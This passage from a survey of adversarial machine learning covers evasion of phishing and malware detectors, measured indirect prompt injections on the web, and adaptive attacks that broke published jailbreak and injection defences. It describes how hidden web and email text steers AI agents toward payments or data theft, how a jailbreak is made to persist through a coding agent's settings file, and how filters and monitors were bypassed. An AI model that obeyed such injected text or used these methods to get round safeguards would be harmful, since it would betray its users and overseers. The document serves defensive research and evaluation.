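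A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic and three members of Apruzzese's team tested this on 126 people, most of them from German-speaking countries. The participants looked at 20 screenshots, two of legitimate pages and 18 of phishing pages that had evaded the commercial detector. The researchers did not reveal that the survey was about phishing, and asked participants how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that each screenshot showed a web page of a popular brand.

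The average rating was about 4 for the phishing pages and about 4.5 for the first five. People with a strong interest in IT were no more suspicious of the first few pages than anyone else, although they became more sceptical later. People who knew a brand well were slightly easier to deceive with a fake of its page.

These ratings do not describe a typical evasive page, because most of the hundreds of screenshots the company supplied were poorly made and the researchers deliberately selected convincing pages as well as crude ones. They showed participants the convincing pages first so that an obvious fake would not raise suspicion early. This order makes it hard to tell whether participants grew warier or the later pages were just less convincing.

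Yuan's team added the missing comparison with ordinary phishing. They recruited 470 people and divided them into two equal groups. Everyone judged 15 pages, seven of them legitimate. In one group, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. In the other, four were pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and four were real evasive pages, drawn from 28 of the 100 that Apruzzese's team had collected. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they probably did better than they would in daily life.

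Three of the four laboratory alterations deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did: adding small images at the foot of the page, showing the password as the user types it, and adding a background image. Pages with the fourth alteration, typing errors, were easier to spot than ordinary phishing, and so were the real evasive pages.

This suggests that real phishers made their pages somewhat less convincing to victims in order to get past the detector, and that a more careful attacker would not have to. The evidence for the first claim is indirect because the researchers had no unaltered versions of the real evasive pages. Those pages may be less convincing only because less careful phishers made them.

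Draganovic's group concludes that a company should first fix the detector's errors on pages that also deceive people. A security engineer would want to know which errors lead to a stolen password, but a robust accuracy score treats all errors alike.

### Network intrusion detectors

There is much less evidence about attacks on intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade one. According to the paper, blind changes are more practical, where the attacker alters the traffic in some simple way without knowing or querying the model. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot set each one freely.

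*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view. It adds that earlier reviews neglected how modern models change over time. An attacker may be targeting a model that the operator has since updated.

These two papers both cite work led by Giovanni Apruzzese for the claim that nobody has found such an attacker, so they are not independent field evidence. The later of the two studies they draw on was mainly about other systems. A study equivalent to the phishing one would need a month of traffic from a working intrusion detector, and analysts to trace how each missed intrusion got through.

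### Researchers who broke commercial detectors

Commercial detectors can fail against someone who studies them. Draganovic et al. mention that Liang et al. cracked Google's phishing page filter in 2016. Two cases from 2019 are better known.

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber found that the model in Cylance's antivirus product was strongly biased towards a particular computer game. When they appended text strings from the game's program file to malicious files, the product accepted most of those files as harmless. Spammers were using a similar method in 2004, when they added innocent words to their messages.

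Will Pearce and Nick Landers studied Proofpoint's commercial email filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. They collected these scores, trained their own model to imitate the filter, and used the copy to work out which words would improve a message's score. Biggio and colleagues had described this substitute-model attack years earlier.

Security researchers developed both methods and made them public. No criminals are publicly known to have copied either one, though a criminal with a working bypass would have good reason to keep it secret.

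The tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggest one reason criminals might not use gradients. In the paper's attack, the gradient indicates which positions in the input to change, and the program then tries several candidates and keeps the best. The gradient identifies the important positions so well that trying many more candidates helps little. The attacker described earlier, who has no gradients, would probably need many more attempts. If attempts are easy and unlimited, making more of them is less trouble than obtaining the model.

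### Instructions hidden in web pages

An indirect prompt injection has to be somewhere a language model will read it, so researchers can search for the attack itself. In April 2026, Google published the results of such a search of Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages.

Google's team worked in three steps:

1. Software searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI".
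2. Google's language model Gemini judged what each passage was for and whether it looked out of place on its page.
3. People checked the results.

The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

Many of the remaining instructions were pranks or attempts at self-promotion. Some were meant to change an AI assistant's tone, and others to make it recommend a business over its rivals. Several site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that streams endless text. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site author's experiment. Some pages contained instructions for the assistant to delete all files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work.

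In 2025, security researchers published more advanced prompts for stealing data, but Google saw no significant use of them. It did see a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts of these injections, so the increase could reflect a fairly small number of pages.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 suspicious phrases. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more using Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

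| Purpose of the instruction | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

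The rows add up to more than 15,387 because some injections have several purposes. The most common wording is a command to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

The people behind these instructions are often site operators rather than criminals. In the Common Crawl data, operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own pages, and many seem to want to stop AI companies from collecting their content. For a company whose software reads the web, they are attackers because they try to make its model misbehave, though they could reply that they are defending their property against the company.

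Hardly any of these instructions are meant for human readers. About 70% are in parts of a web page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers sent with the page. Many also stay in place for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

Khodayari's team also tested whether the instructions work. They took 100 injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

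The average is low partly because some runs failed for other reasons. When the models received the complete server response, they followed the injection in only 0.2% of runs, but 25.8% of runs ended in an error because the input was too long for some models. The test also covered only summaries, so it didn't measure how often an injection would lead an agent to send a file or make a payment. The team sampled from a list of distinct wordings, so a rare instruction was as likely to be selected as one that appears on thousands of pages.

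Both studies cover public pages, so they miss most of what people see after logging in. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they searched only for known wordings and did not examine images.

### Reports of criminal use

Instructions to pay someone are among the clearest signs of criminal intent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on findings by the security company Forcepoint, which appeared the same week as Google's. One page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments. Another had instructions meant to send an agent's payments to a donation link.

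Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari's team saw similar repetition in their data but did not consider it proof of coordination.

Later reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in prompt injection. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described phishing emails, discovered by the security company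 Barracuda, that target both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. These reports establish that criminals are attempting these attacks, but not that the attacks succeed.

Some phishers use hidden text to try to get past AI-based filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes emails in which the sender hid an Adidas newsletter, or a whole romance novel, in a font too small for a person to see. The harmless text is meant to make the filter classify the email as safe. Sublime Security, an email security company, saw a few dozen different cases in one week, but its engineer Luke Wescott said, "We did not see it work".

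The attackers again add innocent words, as spammers have long done. Other attackers write instructions for the model. In June 2025, the security company Check Point found malware containing an instruction for AI-based security tools to answer that they had detected no malware.

ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks* summarises a 2026 report by another security company, CrowdStrike. The report also describes a phishing email with a hidden prompt, but concludes that such techniques had not yet proved consistently effective at scale. Companies that sell protection have an interest in making threats sound serious, so Sublime and CrowdStrike are more credible when they say that an attack did not work, or did not work reliably.

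CrowdStrike also reports that criminals put malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations, and that the tools then generated commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. This is the strongest evidence in this section that criminals have used an organisation's own language model against it. These attacks may not all have been indirect injections, because an attacker who already has access to a computer can directly instruct the AI tools installed on it.

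Criminals also use jailbreaks to get commercial models to help with break-ins, according to a Check Point report summarised in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026). Developers regularly block the prompts that work, so some attackers put their instructions in a settings file that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. The jailbreak then lasts until someone removes the file. Check Point reports that attackers can also get the same help without defeating a commercial model's safeguards, by using stolen accounts, freely available models that they run themselves, or AI tools built for crime.

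Researchers have gone further than most of the criminals in these reports by demonstrating complete attacks on commercial assistants. In one, an email with invisible text made a summary feature display a false security warning. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. The ranking can be right even though incidents are few, because risk also depends on how much damage an attack could do.

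### Attacks that leave no public trace

Attackers can hide from the people who count attacks. Many phishing kits check who is visiting and show a harmless page to anything that looks like a security scanner. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a malicious site could likewise serve prompt injections only to AI agents. Common Crawl would then archive a clean page. Common Crawl also has no access to private mailboxes and company documents, where an attacker could place an instruction for a particular assistant.

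A victim may not notice a successful injection. If an assistant forwards an invoice to a stranger, the mail server records an ordinary message from an authorised account. Tracing that message to the injection would require a record of everything the model had read, and a company that found the cause might prefer not to publish it. Failed attempts can stay on a public page for years, so a count of public pages can include thousands of harmless instructions and miss the few that did damage.

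Attackers' observed behaviour also depends on the defences they face. Phishers have no reason to pay for an optimisation expert while a blurred logo gets past the detector. If the detector learns to recognise blurred logos, phishers may switch to another simple trick or to something closer to the methods in the research literature. The data from July 2022 can't show which, because they only cover attacks on the detector as it was then.

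Google expects prompt injections to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers now use AI to automate their work. Check Point reports that AI already helps less experienced attackers write more capable malware. If it also lets them run published attack code without expert help, gradient methods would require much less of the human labour that has made them unattractive. Repeating the phishing study on recent pages, including some that the detector had confidently passed as harmless, would directly test whether attackers now use these methods.

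## How attacks are used to test a defence

Attackers adjust to the defences they meet, so robustness researchers test a new defence by trying to break it with full knowledge of how it works. They call an attack designed for a specific defence an adaptive attack, and making such attacks the standard test is probably the field's main contribution to method. Security engineers also attack what they want to protect, but they usually attack a whole system and look for any way to cause harm.

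### Designing an attack for one defence

Suppose a company puts a spelling corrector in front of its phishing filter, and the filter then catches 95% of a stored collection of misspelled phishing emails. The senders wrote those emails before the corrector existed, so none of them were trying to get around it. The 95% is therefore a poor estimate of how much phishing the filter would catch from senders who know about the corrector.

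An adaptive test has four steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough for someone to refute it. For example, the filter catches 90% of phishing emails after any change of up to five words, even if the attacker has a copy of the filter and the corrector.
2. Find out what the defence's success depends on. The corrector helps only when the disguise is a spelling mistake that it recognises.
3. Build an attack against that dependency. The tester could look for correctly spelled substitutes, or for mistakes that the corrector turns into harmless words.
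4. Report the worst result from all the attacks tried.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner set out most of these rules in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In their definition, the attacker starts once the defence is complete, uses everything known about it, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can attack again. They compare this last attack to scoring a model on its test data, which developers should not use for tuning.

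The fourth step applies to each input separately. Let $A$ be the set of attacks the tester has tried, and $a(x_i)$ the altered version of input $x_i$ that attack $a$ produces. The measured robust accuracy on $N$ inputs is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a \in A}\, \mathbb{1}\big(f_\theta(a(x_i)) = y_i\big)$$

The minimum is 0 if any attack in $A$ makes the model mislabel $x_i$. Suppose two attacks each get 30 of 100 phishing emails past a filter, and only 10 emails get through with both. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%. The formula gives 50%, because 50 emails get through with at least one of the attacks.

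Adding an attack to the set $A$ can lower the measured accuracy $\hat{R}$ but never raise it, so $\hat{R}$ is an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy on those inputs. One successful attack can refute a claim of security, but a better attack may still exist however many have failed.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Research on image classifiers shows how often a weak test can mislead. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. A year later, they and Athalye examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The papers on these defences claimed white-box robustness but offered no mathematical proof of it.

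Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye's team named obfuscated gradients. The usual attack follows the gradient towards a higher loss, and a defence can make the gradient useless, so that the attack fails to find damaging inputs that still exist. Some defences put a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, in front of the model. Others added randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. Still others passed the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank almost to zero or grew out of control.

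The team adapted its search to counter each trick. It replaced the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaged over many random draws, or rewrote the search in terms of other variables. This defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences in the sample trained the model on adversarial examples, one with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the team could not refute the claims made for either.

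One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his co-authors carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

A tester who fails to break a defence can check whether the attack is at fault. If the attacker may change the image without limit, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. A white-box attack is suspect if a black-box attack does better, because full knowledge of the model should not make an attack weaker. A gradient search is also suspect if random guesses find errors that it missed.

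Defence papers were slow to improve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observed that other researchers soon showed that most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether these defences were now robust, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen from three leading conferences, covering a range of ideas. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), they reported circumventing all thirteen. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

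The table gives examples from the 2018 and 2020 studies. All use small $L_\infty$ limits, but the datasets differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defence | Year of the re-test | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | Accuracy after the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, trained on adversarial examples | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
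| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer | 2020 | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, trained on adversarial examples | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Two of these defences reduced robustness. In the 2018 tests, a model trained on adversarial examples alone had 47% accuracy under attack, at the same limit as the pixel encoding. Adding the encoding lowered this to 30%. The encoding hampered the search for adversarial examples during training as well as testing, so the combined model had trained against a weak attack.

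### How a reused attack can miss

The designers of the thirteen defences often tested them with an attack that had beaten some earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues show why this can fail with a detector that adds random noise to an image and watches how the model's scores change. Let $z_i(x)$ be the score the model gives to class $i$, $y$ the class it predicts, and $\nu$ the noise. For every other class $i$, the detector computes

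$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[z_i(x+\nu) - z_y(x+\nu)\big] + \big[z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big]$$

and rejects the image if the sum is too large. With an ordinary image, the noise changes little and the two parts roughly cancel out. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image close to the boundary between classes, so noise easily flips the label and the expectation is too high. An attack that raises the loss as far as possible makes the model abnormally confident, so the difference in the second bracket is too high. Standard attacks do one or the other, and the detector's designers reported catching 71.4% of the altered images.

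The 2020 team instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of them. When the search also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none, although it still raised some false alarms on ordinary images.

Another of the thirteen defences combined three networks with random sampling and a separate detector. It mislabelled unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model got it wrong. Taking more random samples would fix this, but each prediction would require more computation.

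The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr's team concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. The evidence for this history comes largely from a small group, since Carlini co-wrote both studies. But the attacks are public, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, while the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

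### Twelve defences for language models

Tests of language-model defences then repeated the old mistakes. Many papers used a fixed list of known jailbreaks or injections, and others ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues consider these tests worse than those in image research a decade earlier. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences of four kinds.

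- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that software has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) adjust the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate detectors that block suspicious text.
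- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign that the text has taken over. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the untrusted text.

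Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored them, selected the best and updated its method. Gradient attacks estimated which words to replace, but they proved unreliable on text, and the team used them only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed texts, and further training rewarded the ones that worked. The team also gave this model the part of each defence paper that explained how the defence worked. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per case. The fourth attack was a public contest for human attackers.

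The next table shows the results of the search attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defence in place.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
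|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Testing a new defence on that model with the fixed attack would have shown perfect protection, whether or not the defence worked.

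The remaining defences did no better. In the test by MetaSecAlign's designers, the fixed attack had succeeded in 2% of cases, but the search attack succeeded in 96%. The reinforcement learning attack beat RPO in 98% of cases, and Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the team bypassed it every time, and the attacked model performed the attacker's chosen task with more than 80% accuracy.

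On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95% with a full description of it. With the description, the attack found texts that gave different instructions depending on whether the agent was summarising. The filters failed because many of the successful texts resembled workplace rules and presented the attacker's task as a step the user's own request required. A filter that blocked such texts would also block many genuine messages.

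### What the human contest measured

The contest had over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and watched the agent respond, without knowing whether a defence was in place. Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the search attack in 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. The contestants succeeded in all 29, and the search attack succeeded in 69%.

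This comparison favours the human contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search attack had a single run. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The result therefore supports opening a test to many people, but is weaker evidence that a typical person does better than the search attack.

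The contest also recorded the share of all submissions that succeeded. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. MELON failed by the standard of the 29 scenarios, but at these rates an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average with MELON, compared with nine without it. That difference matters if the system locks people out after ten attempts.

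The effect was inconsistent. The share rose from 1.9% to 2.4% when MELON was added to one version of GPT-5, and from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was added to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The contest used only one task pair for each defence, and the contestants' skill and effort varied.

Robustness researchers deliberately ignore how much effort an attack takes. Athalye's team wrote that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr's team asked whether anyone could break a defence, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. A security engineer would also want to know the effort required, called the work factor. The results of the search attack suggest that it was low, since the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence, counting only successful cases. A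 real attacker might need more queries, because the search attack on the filters could see their confidence scores.

Nasr's team left systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text out of the twelve defences, because the injections could not have changed the plan in most of the chosen tasks. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the results can't be used to rank them. The team accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, who make up most of the attackers in the field data so far.

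### Why language models are harder to test

A language-model test can go wrong even if the attack is strong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problems in language-model research are now harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in image research. Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote this paper, so it is partly a judgement on their own field.

When an attacker alters an image, the tester knows the correct label and can measure the change. Neither is possible with a jailbreak. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. If every harmful output counts as a success, then so does a model repeating a harmful sentence on request, which reveals no weakness. For these reasons, Rando and colleagues defend the older test, which allowed only small changes to the input. Passing it was not enough to make a model secure, but a robust model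 would have to pass it, and everyone could compare results.

Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one, as a successful attack. An attacker can also cause the judge to misclassify an output. If the defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, the filter will block the outputs that the judge would have counted and let through the ones it misses. In tests by Nasr's team, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. The team checked all its reported attacks by hand.

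Researchers also need to test whether a defended model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks. This is harder for language models than for image classifiers, which have a test set, because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks. The loss of usefulness can be large, as in the AgentDojo figures, where two of the filters cut the share of completed tasks from 74% to 39%.

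Companies often update their models without announcing it, so a second laboratory may be testing a different system under the same name. A published attack success rate is then hard to reproduce or to compare with the rate for a newer defence.

Rando's group also wrote that people still find better attacks than software does. In the contest later in 2025, the search attack beat two of the three people who tried every scenario, which suggests that the gap is narrowing, at least for prompt injection.

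*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures an attacker's ability to adapt. A language model attacks agents in 21 scenarios over several rounds. The attacker has access to the earlier responses and can change its approach, but the defending model has no memory of previous rounds. When only the first turn counts, the attack succeeds in 0 to 1% of cases, so a test that allowed one attempt would make these agents look almost perfectly secure.

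### Testing a whole system

A company that deploys the mail assistant needs to know how often the model follows an injected instruction and whether an attacker can exploit mistakes in the software around the model. That software controls which emails the model sees and what happens to its output.

Evtimov and colleagues looked for such mistakes in machine learning software that a company had deployed at scale. Their team had expertise in AI robustness, machine learning theory, reliability and systems security, and had full access to the software and the models. They developed attacks against the complete system and found that the vulnerabilities were often in the code that combined the outputs of several models.

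In one pattern, a model was supposed to stop invalid inputs before they reached other models. When it failed, the later models received data they were not built to handle, and an attacker who had prepared the input could compromise the whole system. Even a merely unusual input made the later models and code behave unpredictably, which revealed information that could help an attacker find a better input.

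Better models would not necessarily fix this. Suppose the mail server first uses one model to identify the type of file attached to an email, and sends only documents to the phishing model. If the code delivers files of unknown type without further checks, an attacker can bypass the phishing model by getting the first model to classify a file as "unknown". Retraining the phishing model on adversarial examples would improve its robust accuracy but leave this route open.

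Evtimov's group doesn't name the product or count the flaws, so their study can't show how common such flaws are elsewhere. It does show that testing each model on its own would have missed some of the problems that mattered in this product. It also supports bringing in outsiders, since security engineers generally hold that the people who design a system shouldn't be the only ones to evaluate it. Some would publish the details for anyone to examine, following Kerckhoffs's reasoning, but publishing a machine learning model's parameters makes white-box attacks possible. A private audit avoids that, although fewer people then look for flaws.

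Microsoft has a permanent team for this work, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes its experience with more than 100 of the company's products. The team sees its job as imitating real attacks on complete systems, going beyond safety benchmarks for models. It uses a common scheme to describe threats, which makes it easier to relate findings from different products, and draws eight general lessons, illustrated with case studies. With so many products, the paper has a much broader base than the Evtimov study. But Microsoft was examining its own products and chose which cases to publish, and readers can't learn from case studies how often an attack would succeed.

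### Success rates and routes to harm

Benchmarks and system tests serve different purposes. A benchmark fixes the tasks, the attacker's powers and the definition of success, then gives a success rate that other people can try to reproduce. Developers need this rate to choose between two models or to check whether an update made a model worse. Evtimov and colleagues criticise benchmarks for holding the attacker's abilities fixed, because real attackers look for inputs the designers did not imagine.

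An attack's success rate alone is a poor measure of the damage it can do. Suppose an injected email makes the mail assistant try to forward an invoice 2% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends 100 such emails has about an 87% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$). But if the mail server refuses to send invoices to unknown addresses, any successes may be harmless.

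A system test could check whether the server really refuses. A tester might discover that the rule covers new messages but not calendar invitations, and use an invitation to send an invoice out. One demonstration proves that the route exists and shows the company what to fix. The company can make the repair without estimating a success rate, although the rate would help it decide how urgent the repair is.

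The demonstration applies to one version of one product. Another company's assistant may have no calendar, and the same company may change its server next month. Failure to find an attack route is also weak evidence of security, especially if the testers had little time or could not see the code. Nasr and colleagues conclude the same about their own benchmarks, on which a defence can at best survive a serious attempt to break it.

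A benchmark can estimate how often the assistant obeys the injected text, and a system test can establish what an attacker can do when it obeys. To combine the results, the company has to run both tests under the same threat model. A rate measured with white-box access, for instance, could greatly overstate the danger from a stranger who sends one email.

### The dispute over red teaming

People use "red teaming" for all of these activities. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a particular kind of adversary attacking a working organisation. Microsoft's team uses the term for attacks on complete AI products, while Nasr's team applied it to contestants writing injections for simulated tasks. A company that says it has red teamed a model could mean either of these last two tests, which leave very different questions unanswered.

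This vagueness is one reason critics call red-teaming security theatre, meaning that it reassures people without making them safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) examines six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. It relies on public reports and news stories, and the companies had not disclosed all their methods.

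Without those methods, an outsider can't tell whether a team found few problems because there were few or because it hardly looked. This worry is realistic, since most designers of the twelve broken defences had also reported attack success close to zero. But the criticism doesn't apply to every exercise. If a team finds a way to steal invoices and the company blocks it, users are safer even if the report stays secret. The Microsoft report acknowledges scepticism about whether current red teaming works, and presents its lessons partly in response.

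*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Its main argument is that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or in ordinary software, so a team that tests only one of these is not imitating a real adversary.

In a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, all the AI papers reported exploiting an AI component and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported agreeing on terms before the test, scanning the system for weaknesses, analysing the vulnerabilities found or exploiting conventional software. Part of this contrast comes from how the review sorted the papers, since a paper about an AI red team will almost always involve attacking AI. What companies do in private may also differ from what is published. The lack of reported preparation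 is more informative, because AI red teams could also agree on a scope and a threat model before testing.

Cyber red teams work under written rules of engagement, which set the scope, the methods allowed, the legal protection for the testers and what happens to the findings. They also share well-maintained tools, whereas many AI red-teaming tools are code left over from research projects. Sinha and colleagues think AI teams could adopt these practices faster than they could invent their own. Requiring a threat model would also expose some weak results. For example, a jailbreak that yields instructions anyone can find with a web search may count as a success on a benchmark, but it gives the attacker nothing new.

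Opponents of a merger say that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cybersecurity's structure would hold back a fast-changing field. They prefer separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and separate disclosure centres. AI does differ in at least one respect. Cyber red teams mainly look for harm to an organisation, but a chatbot may worsen a user's mental health without an intruder or a broken rule in the system.

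Sinha's group accept that such harms need other experts, such as psychologists, and would add them to the team. That seems workable for a product like the mail assistant, where an outsider wants the invoices and could use the model to get them. The value of the cybersecurity tradition is less clear when there is no adversary to imitate. A test of how a chatbot treats a distressed user may resemble a clinical study more than a simulated break-in, and using "red teaming" for both this kind of test and break-ins makes it harder to see what a company has tested.

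## What making the model itself more robust achieves

If a test finds a hundred emails that fool a company's phishing filter, the company can use them to retrain the filter. Researchers have retrained image classifiers this way since the first deep-learning papers on adversarial examples, and developers of language models now do much the same with prompt injections.

### Attack, add the failures, retrain

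Adversarial training, the method behind the formula of Mądry and colleagues, means repeatedly attacking the current model, adding the altered inputs it gets wrong to the training data with their correct labels, and retraining.

The loop has to repeat because retraining moves the weak spots. A filter trained to catch one set of reworded emails will still miss others, and only a new attack on the updated filter can find them. Mądry and colleagues therefore run a new attack on every batch of training images.

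Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Each attack step needs a gradient, which takes about as long to compute as an ordinary update of the model. With ten attack steps per update, training requires eleven such computations instead of one, so a one-day run takes about eleven days. A weaker attack would save time, but the model may then stay vulnerable to strong ones, as happened with the defence that encoded pixel values coarsely.

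Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were less accurate by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the attack limit. About half of the comparisons used a related design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one. Without those comparisons, the range is 4 to 14 points.

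The averages include many older models, and some newer ones lose less accuracy. In RobustBench's tables, an undefended network of a common design labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. A hardened network of the same design from 2023 reaches 92.44%, helped by extra training images from a generative model. Bunzel argues that buyers need this kind of comparison, because a loss of two points may be acceptable in exchange for robustness, while a loss of ten could make the model unusable. In the phishing filter, lost accuracy would send more genuine mail to quarantine or let more ordinary phishing into inboxes.

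### Where image robustness stands

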